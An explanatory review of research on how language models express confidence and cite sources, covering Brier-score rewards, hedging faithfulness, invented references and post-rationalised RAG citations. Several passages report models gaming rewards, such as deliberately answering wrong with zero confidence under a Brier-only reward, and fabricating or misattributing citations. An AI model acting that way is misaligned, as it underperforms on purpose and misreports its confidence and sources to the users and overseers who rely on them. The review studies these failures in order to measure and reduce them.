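A model can also answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward it for both parts of the response. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². When p is 0.7, a model that states 70 per cent earns 0.49 on average, while one that states 100 per cent earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

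Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary documents removed, and also tested it on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that gives every answer 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures that separation as the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

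| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error / AUROC | Other sets: calibration error / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 39.7% | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 |

The combined reward improved both measures with almost no loss of accuracy. The better separation carried over almost completely to the other sets, but the confidence levels did not and were still off by 21 points on average. A model trained on mathematics transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects.

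The stated confidence of the model trained with the correctness-only reward did not predict whether its answers were right. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers did, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, so the model had a usable signal that its stated confidence did not reflect. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with the combined reward helped far more than adding text that looks like careful reflection, and the resulting model had an error of 0.09 even without writing any analysis.

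The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. A model rewarded only on the Brier score can score perfectly by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking*. When they trained Qwen2.5 3B on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

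Adding a reward for correctness does not always stop the model from giving up. If the Brier term counts double, a model that has probability p of being correct and reports p as its confidence earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. On a version of HotpotQA with documents removed, this reward cut accuracy from 63 to 53 per cent on easy questions and from 21 to 10 per cent on hard ones, compared with rewarding correctness alone. On the DeepMath problems, the model got almost nothing right, though it could otherwise solve about half of those at the easiest level. On another mathematics set, the same reward did little harm.

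Tan and colleagues report that some of the hacked models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. This looks like an admission of ignorance and would get a perfect score on a calibration measure, but the model may have been able to answer. Tan and colleagues prove that some reward designs, including Damani and colleagues', do not create an incentive to respond this way. Damani and colleagues' reward also kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training in their experiments.

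### Setting the threshold in the prompt

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on what it is being used for. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions, then giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At a target of 0.6 the penalty is 1.5, which matches Kang and colleagues' second scheme with its scores halved.

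This proposal is closely related to the Brier reward. A model that states 70 per cent confidence would answer at any target up to 70 per cent and abstain at higher ones. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the reward over possible targets and, with a suitable weighting, gets correctness plus the Brier score. The user can then apply any threshold to the stated confidence.

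Training a model to follow a confidence target directly proved harder. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the error rate stayed almost the same whatever target the prompt gave. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the way GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. In a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the normalised scores are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, whether the penalty was 1 point (a target of 0.5) or 9 points (a target of 0.9). Most groups contained only one or two distinct scores, so the size of the penalty seldom affected training.

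He and colleagues removed the division. The largest penalties could then dominate training, so they also scaled down the rewards at high targets, gradually strengthening this adjustment during training. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the target for Qwen3 4B from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19 to 49 per cent and accuracy when answering from about 68 to 81 per cent. On competition mathematics, wrong answers disappeared much faster than right ones as the target rose, so the model was selective about which questions it declined.

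An accuracy of 81 per cent falls short of a 90 per cent target, and most of the shortfall comes from questions about obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, where the model knew about one answer in twenty, it missed the target by 38 points on average, although the average target was only 45 per cent. He and colleagues point out that errors on this test usually reflect missing knowledge, which leaves few questions the model could have answered correctly. But missing knowledge is the main reason to say "I don't know", and a model that always abstained would have scored zero on their measure, compared with this model's −0.107. A version with 30 billion parameters did no better, at −0.132. The training questions came from mathematics and HotpotQA, so neither model was trained to abstain on facts this obscure.

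## Hedging words and the confidence behind them

Damani and colleagues trained a model to give a percentage with each answer. Assistants more often express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think". Judging those words involves three quantities. *Perceived confidence* is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be correct, based on the phrase. *Model confidence* is the model's own certainty in its answer, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how many answers agree. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct.

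A hedge can match one of these quantities but not another. Suppose a model answers two batches of 50 questions, and readers take "certainly" to mean about 95 per cent and "likely" to mean 60 to 65 per cent.

| Batch | Model confidence | Accuracy | Wording that fits the model's confidence | Wording that fits accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 60% | "Certainly" | "Likely" |
| Second | 65% | 60% | "Likely" | "Likely" |

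The first batch contains popular misconceptions, which the model repeats consistently. If the model writes "likely" on all 100 answers, its wording is calibrated, but readers can't tell that its answers are stable in one batch and vary in the other. If it writes "certainly" on the first batch, its wording is *faithful*, meaning that it matches the model's own confidence, but it presents 20 wrong answers as certain. A hedge should signal low model confidence, so even perfectly faithful hedging doesn't warn readers about confident mistakes.

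### What readers take from a hedge

The example gives each phrase a fixed meaning, but real readers interpret the same phrase differently. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. Readers also took "possible" to mean a higher probability when the stakes were higher, as with deafness compared with insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent the perceived confidence of a sentence as a spread of values. This distinguishes a phrase that most readers put near 60 per cent from one that some put at 30 and others at 90.

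How often a model hedges and how readers respond also vary by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o answer exam questions in five languages and express its confidence in each answer. About 15 per cent of its strongly worded answers were wrong, from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin. It hedged more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual participants were also more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese and rely on the answer anyway, which cancelled the benefit of the extra hedging. Rathi and colleagues also cite evidence that people rely on a plain statement even more than on an emphatic one, so leaving out a hedge also conveys confidence.

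### Where the habit comes from

Hedging phrases already appear in the text used to pre-train a model. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 318 million parameters from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. They did not fine-tune the model, so the experiment concerns only pre-training.

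The model had some information about which historical events were real, but its hedging did not reflect it. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was 2.4 times as high for invented events as for real ones. Chen and colleagues sampled 30 to 50 responses to each question and counted phrases such as "do not know". These appeared in 8.3 per cent of responses to familiar questions and 3.5 per cent of responses to unfamiliar ones, a discrimination of about −0.05.

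They attribute the reversal to a convention in the old texts, where officials often begin a reply with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model learned to use this courtesy in the kind of exchange where it occurs, and unfamiliar questions did not resemble those exchanges.

The difference is statistically fragile because the test behind it (p = 0.023) compares seven snapshots of one training run, which are not independent. Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive. English models from the GPT-2 family, also without fine-tuning, hedged about 4 per cent of the time on both kinds of question, and three Japanese models almost never hedged. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs explicit training, such as RLHF, before it can express ignorance. Their experiment cannot establish this because they did not fine-tune any models. It does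 suggest that a model's hedges can already be tied to a style of writing before fine-tuning starts.

Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in 10,000 examples from each of four public instruction-tuning datasets. Expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of doubt in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. However, most of the expressions in every dataset except Aya were neutral or ambiguous, which makes the imbalance less clear. The counts also don't show whether each expression suited the claim beside it, or whether a model trained on the data would copy the imbalance.

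Preference training may push further in the same direction. Ulmer and colleagues cite work by Kaitlyn Zhou and others, which found that reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. If a reward model penalises every hedge, RL will discourage hedging even where the model being trained is unsure.

### Whether hedges follow the model's confidence

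Several studies have measured hedges in finished models. They show how closely wording and confidence agree, but not which stage of training is responsible. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a score that later studies adopted. For each response they calculate

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between perceived confidence and model confidence

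where the average runs over the claims in the response. Another language model judges the perceived confidence, and 20 more answers to the same question supply the model confidence. The final score, called cMFG, gives equal weight to every level of model confidence from 0 to 1.

A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Uninformative wording can score higher than this, although Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as its mark. If a model attaches the same hedge to every answer, and readers take that hedge to mean 50 per cent, its gap averages 0.25. It then scores 0.75 without distinguishing any answer from another. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence.

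The five GPT and Gemini models in the study scored 0.52 to 0.57 by default on two sets of factual questions. They never hedged, even when their repeated answers contradicted one another. Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on one set and 0.59 on the other when the prompt told it to hedge if uncertain. Adding worked examples of good hedging brought those scores back down to 0.53 and 0.54. Even in the best-scoring cases, the correlation between wording and confidence was weak.

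*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, including mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. It also replaced the judge, because scores from the original set-up correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings of 300 hedged answers, compared with 0.67 for the new one. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best prompt for each dataset. The wording of the instruction made little difference.

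Prompts that told the models to reflect on their own confidence worked better, raising scores by up to 61 per cent. A prompting method designed to match confidence to accuracy cut GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.21 on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure subjects. Making a model's stated confidence fit its accuracy can evidently make it a worse fit for the model's own confidence.

The social setting can also change how a model hedges. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The link between wording and accuracy also varied greatly between roles. The questions were identical, so their difficulty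 cannot explain the change.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with accuracy rather than with model confidence. They collected human ratings of hedged sentences and trained a small network to predict the confidence readers would perceive. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-5's default wording separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised this only to 0.53. The same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, so some models have a usable signal that their default wording largely leaves out.

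### A private vocabulary

A hedging phrase could be informative even if people misread it. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80 per cent confident, anyone who knew this could infer its confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence across all the sentences that used it. They then used seven metrics to test, among other things, whether these averages stayed consistent within a task and across tasks, and how much they differed between phrases.

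Within a task, the averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, which rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 on other tasks. The phrases also had similar meanings, since the standard deviation of their averages within a dataset was only 8 to 29 per cent of the mean. For example, if the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 20 per cent of that, most phrases fall between 0.64 and 0.96.

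The ranking of phrases by confidence looked more stable, but Liu and Cohan counted a plain statement as one of the phrases. The table shows how well the rankings on different datasets agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Plain statements included | Plain statements excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.46 | 0.18 |
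| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, whether a model hedges seems to indicate something about its confidence, but which hedge it uses indicates much less. Larger models used their phrases more consistently across tasks but did not distinguish them more sharply. Prompts like those that raised scores in *MetaFaith* can bring a model's wording closer to what human readers expect, but they made the phrases less distinct in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried them on.

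### One model through its training stages

Measuring the same model at successive stages gives better evidence of what training does. Liu and colleagues tested three stages of Tülu 3 8B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, the pre-trained model it was built from. The last column of the table gives the correlation, across datasets, between how certain the responses sounded and how confident the model was.

| Stage | Score by default | Score with the best prompt | Correlation |
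|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| After SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| After training on preferences | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| After RL | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu and colleagues suggest, based on the slight rise in the third column, that RL may help a model follow an instruction to hedge. But the correlation between wording and confidence had disappeared by the end of preference training and barely returned afterwards. Both findings can hold because a model can raise its score by hedging more often, whether or not it hedges the answers it is less confident in.

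This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the link between hedging words and confidence, but the evidence is limited. The correlations compare averages for whole datasets rather than individual answers, and each training stage changed many things at once. The link can also be weak before fine-tuning, as in Qwen2.5 7B, where the correlation was only 0.14.

### Training a model to hedge

Researchers can also tie stated confidence to accuracy in the training examples. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) sorted addition and subtraction problems into types, measured how often GPT-3 got each type right, and trained it by SFT to state that percentage as its confidence. The percentages were crude because every problem of a type got the same one. By the same rule, 10 × 10 would get a low confidence, since GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying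 two-digit numbers. In another version, the model chose one of five confidence labels, and meaningless names worked slightly better than words such as "lowest". The answers stayed fixed, so any change in the results came from the stated confidence.

They then tested the model on new kinds of problem, using the squared error that Damani and colleagues later built into a reward. They compared it with a baseline that always gave the same confidence, chosen to minimise error on the training problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model's error was 22.0 per cent, against 34.1 for the baseline. On multiplication and division, the model's error was 15.5 per cent, against 15.3 for the baseline, so the training gave no advantage there.

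The first result needs careful interpretation because those questions were much easier for GPT-3 than the training problems, so the constant was far too low. Based on the published figures, a constant set to the right level would have had an error of about 24.4. Most of the advantage could therefore have come from raising confidence on the whole set, without distinguishing between questions. Raising confidence because a new set is easier would still be a limited form of transfer.

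Training can also make one kind of phrase a useful sign of accuracy while failing with another. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) describes versions of GPT-3 trained to add an expression of doubt or of certainty, depending on the probability of the top answer. The model trained to express doubt was right 74 per cent of the time when it did so and 83 per cent when it didn't. The model trained to express certainty learned to use emphatic phrases, but it was right 79 per cent of the time with or without them.

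Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, based the labels on each model's confidence in its individual answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how much each answer agreed with the others. A second model then inserted a phrase matching that level of agreement into each answer, ranging from "impossible" through "possible" to "certain". SFT on these sentences taught the model no new facts, because every answer was its own. The method also avoids the usual problem with labellers, because the wording of each example reflects how confident the model was.

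Fine-tuning raised the cMFG score of OLMo 2 13B on new PopQA questions from 0.52 to 0.78, whereas an instruction to hedge had raised it only to 0.58. A model can score 0.75 by giving every answer the same middling hedge, so interpreting the score requires looking at the mix of phrases. The trained model called 34 per cent of its answers "impossible", 7 per cent "possible" and 2 per cent "certain", and gave most of the others phrases in between. Taking the middle of each phrase's range as its meaning, the same mix assigned at random would have scored about 0.63, which is well below 0.78, so the model's hedges did follow its confidence.

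The model scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA without further training. These scores are encouraging, but they alone cannot rule out a drift towards middling hedges on unfamiliar material. Eikema and colleagues say that these sets are not strictly outside the training domain, since all three consist of short factual questions. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on Natural Questions and by less on the other two.

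The method can produce odd sentences. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. The word reflects disagreement among the model's answers, but a reader could take it as a claim about Elsley, especially if the model had used "impossible" instead. Eikema and colleagues also acknowledge that their training does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

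Tao and colleagues tested transfer with AUROC, which a model cannot raise by hedging every answer equally. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 200 SimpleQA questions, each with 40 sentences whose wording matched how much the model's own answers varied. AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on other SimpleQA questions and from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of search queries absent from the training data. Before fine-tuning, an instruction to hedge had brought the model only to 0.57. Calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on NQ-Open, but only from 0.78 to 0.76 on SimpleQA.

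This is the clearest sign that trained hedges can stay informative on new questions, though again the questions were short and factual. Some of the gain may come from abstention, because the training sentences included refusals to answer and refusals count as zero confidence in the AUROC. The training sentences also paired hedges based on the model's doubt about its own answers with the reference answer, which the model often would not have known.

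Yeh and colleagues correct a model's wording after it answers, without changing the model itself. Their system estimates how confident a response sounds, adjusts that estimate using questions with known answers, and has a language model rewrite the response with a more suitable hedge. Across five models, this improved calibration by up to 58 per cent on the kinds of question used to make the adjustment. The answering model still has not learned when to hedge.

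## Citations and the sources an answer used

Readers can check a citation, unlike a hedge, by looking it up. They may find that the cited work does not exist or does not support the statement. A citation also fails if the source supports the statement but the model did not use it to produce the statement, and readers cannot see this by checking the source.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is *correct* if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* if the model relied on the source to produce the statement. The paper studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 says that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 says that Berlin has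 the best nightlife.

| How the model reaches "Berlin" | Document cited | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it in document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers it, then finds a document that agrees | 1 | Yes | No |
| Remembers it, then finds a document containing the word | 2 | No | No |

Wallat and colleagues call it *post-rationalisation* when a model answers from memory and then finds a source that fits the answer. The cases in the first two rows produce identical text, so a reader cannot tell them apart by checking the answer against its source. The difference matters because a model that ignored document 1 might have given the same answer and citation even if the document's content had been different.

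### References to works that do not exist

Models still often invent references when they work from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply the missing reference without searching the web. In 55.4 per cent of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 per cent.

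Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10.2 per cent of its responses, but it declined 52.1 per cent of the requests. Of the references it did supply, 21.3 per cent were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3 per cent of requests and invented a reference in 13.0 per cent of its responses. Topaz and colleagues could not measure how many of the declined references Opus 4.8 would have got right, so it is unknown how well the model separated those from the ones it would have got wrong.

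References to real papers also contained invented details. When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 51.7 per cent of the time. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author and made-up co-authors.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines when invented citations appear in training by following three open models, two from the Tülu 3 family and one OLMo 2, from pre-training to final release. Every version answered the same 900 questions about law, science and medicine. When the prompt didn't mention citations, a fine-tuned model had a 34 per cent chance of including at least one invented citation. Asking for at least two citations raised this to 74 per cent, while asking for a longer answer raised it only to 45 per cent. For the pre-trained models, asking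 for citations lowered the chance from 9 per cent to 1 per cent.

Most of the increase had already appeared by the end of SFT. The pre-trained models cited something in only 5 to 21 per cent of their responses, compared with 55 to 67 per cent after SFT, so this does not mean that they were more careful. A fourth pre-trained model, Qwen2.5 72B, which Naboulsi added later, invented more when asked for citations, as the fine-tuned models did. A response counted as a failure if even one of its citations was invented, so citing more raises the failure rate by itself. Adjusting for the number of citations considerably reduced the effect of asking for them but did not remove it.

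These results fit a model that has learned to produce citations without learning to stop when it has no source. Naboulsi tested whether the cause was *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Reward hacking should have made invented citations increase most steeply on questions about real but obscure works, but it did not. A simple scorer using only the surface features of citations did rate the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model's answer above the pre-trained model's in 86 per cent of pairs, almost entirely because it contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. The large rise in invented citations during SFT, which uses no reward, also suggests that imitation accounts for much of the increase.

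At least one of these models had internal information that its citations did not reflect. Naboulsi trained a probe on Tülu 3 8B's internal activity as it wrote citations. On new questions, the probe separated invented citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at this task, so the signal seems specific to citations.

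Many invented references end up in the scientific literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in the indexes had always made some references impossible to match to a known work, so the researchers counted only the increase since chatbots became common. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. When they traced biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there.

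### Real sources that do not support the answer

A model that can search the web has less need to invent a source, but it may still cite the wrong one. *Deep research agents* search for many sources and write a report from them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses in the output of commercial models and these agents were invented.

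Citations that exist but do not fully support the claim are much more common than invented ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that almost all the papers and trials they cited existed. Of 4,649 such citations, 37.4 per cent fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7 per cent supported part of it and 15.9 per cent pointed to the wrong paper. With a second judging model, the share of wrong papers was 10.6 per cent, so the split depends on the judge.

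Two cases in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) show why a checker needs to test separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. One AI-written investment report stated that the UK competition regulator had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024. The government page it cited was real but gave the date as 3 November. Another report correctly gave $35 billion as the price of the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, but cited a page that had apparently never existed.

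Audits of public products find similar problems. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents, found that only 40 to 80 per cent of the agents' citations were accurate. The agents' own sources did not support 74.6 per cent of the statements from YouChat's agent and 97.5 per cent of those from Perplexity's. Some systems also listed sources they never cited in the text, which made their answers look better supported than they were.

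Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. In 2026 the AI start-up Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results, and found about nine in ten accurate. The Decoder reports that the linked pages did not fully support 37 per cent of the correct answers when Google used its Gemini 2 model, and 56 per cent when it used the more accurate Gemini 3. Some of the content in those answers presumably came from the model's memory or from pages they did not link to.

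### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues designed a test for citations to sources that the model did not use. In the version that Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran, it has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The experimenter copies four consecutive words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
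3. The model answers the same question again from the altered passages.

The passage the model first cited stays in the prompt, and the words copied into the altered passage add no real evidence to it. If the model then cites the altered passage instead, the test counts the citation as post-rationalised.

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5 7B Instruct who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary.

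Wallat and colleagues first ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to give answers with citations. When they planted words in a random document, the model cited it in 12 per cent of cases. The rate was 57 per cent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had cited for something else. These rates cover only cases in which the copied statement reappeared in the second answer, and they do not measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted words.

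Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control that makes every other change to the passages but leaves out the planted words. They report the difference as the attributable rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

Their main measure uses passages that the search system returned but the model did not cite. Removing the planted words from such a passage restores the original prompt exactly. Because the model always outputs the most probable next token, it repeats its first answer, which did not cite that passage, so the control rate is zero. They also replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question. Without planted words, the models cited the replacement in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

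The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had selected these passages because the first answer cited them, so the citation rate without planted words was 100 per cent. After planting, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Without the control, this would look like very frequent post-rationalisation, but the attributable rate was negative, between −10 and −21 points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the copied sentence, the attributable rate was positive, at 11 to 20 points, though three of the four datasets had too few questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the copied statement itself, so this artefact need not affect their figure of 55 per cent.

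### Whether rewarding correct answers improves citations

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which their developers had trained with RL from the same Qwen model. The rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, and not on the citations. The table gives the attributable rate for passages that the first answer did not cite.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
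|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was clearly better than the original model. The only statistically significant change was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth, and this was not significant under two alternative measures.

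The test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a change of that size would have halved the original model's rate, so a very large improvement is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a reduction of a third.

All four models had the same 7-billion-parameter base, and larger models may behave differently. Khan and Bhuyan gave each model the same five passages to keep the evidence constant, but the agents had been trained to run several searches of their own and may cite differently when they choose what to read. The comparison also did not include a model fine-tuned on the same data without RL, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

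### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan's test does not establish their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. It shows that planted words drew a citation away from its original source 14 per cent of the time, but not how often the model had ignored that source. In the *Dark Knight* example, the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article in its first answer and then chosen a different citation when it saw the altered passages.

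A model that moves its citation to the altered passage may be following the prompt rather than making a mistake. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained some of the words in the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility, but they did not check the cases by hand to see how often it applies. The explanation is weak in the *Dark Knight* example, where the planted words stop before naming Ledger's role. Wallat and colleagues add that the test assumes inserted text does not change how the model reaches its answer, an assumption they did not check.

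The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then carefully pick a document that says so. That citation is unfaithful because the answer didn't come from the document, yet the model may keep it however many matching words an experimenter plants in other documents. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than the attributable rate. The test does show that matching words can determine which source a model cites, even when a better source is available.

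Changing the cited source would give more direct evidence. If the model relied on the article about Ledger, replacing his name in it with another actor's should change the answer, or at least what the model cites for it. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition for a faithful citation, but their experiment does not test it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies the idea to legal reasoning by altering the authority a model names and checking whether the model's verdict depends on that authority.

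van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the decision to cite inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked, for example, for the capital of Uganda, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied parts of the network's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model leaned towards opening a citation bracket or ending the sentence.

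Replacing the model's activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Activity at the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and that it can compute whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer.

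This helps explain how a citation can be correct without being faithful, but the examples were very simple. In one-sentence documents like these, a matching name is a good sign that the document contains the answer, so the model had little need for a better check. The experiment also did not measure whether the model took the answer from the document or from memory.

### Training models to cite

Training on examples can teach a model to cite sources that exist without teaching it to cite sources that support its claims. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about tables and cite the relevant cells at each step. They began with SFT on about 900 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, then used RL with a reward that included a score for how well the cited cells supported each step. A separate model produced this score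 by estimating the probability that the cells' contents implied the step. The table gives averages across the six models.

| Training | Cited cells that exist | Support score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.03 |
| SFT | 99% | 0.22 |
| SFT, then RL | 99% | 0.83 |

Most of the first improvement came from learning the output format, because the untrained models' output was unreadable more than 60 per cent of the time, which counted as failure. After SFT, nearly every citation pointed to a real cell, but the cell often did not support the step. The support score, which Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call "faithfulness", measures whether citations are correct and cannot show whether the model used the cited cells.

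The results suggest that SFT taught the models to copy the form of a citation without its connection to the claim. The experiment does not rule out that SFT could teach that connection, because the training examples were checked only for whether the cited cells existed, not for whether those cells supported the steps. The size of the improvement from RL is uncertain, since the same automatic scorer provided both the reward and the test. A model could raise its score by writing steps that merely restate the cited cells.

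With the support score removed, the reward still covered correct answers and readable output, but the only parts of a good citation it rewarded were the visible ones: citations had to be few and point to real cells. Training with this reward lowered the support score of Llama 3 8B from 0.29 after SFT to 0.03, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.23 to 0.12. Their answers were about as accurate as with the full reward.

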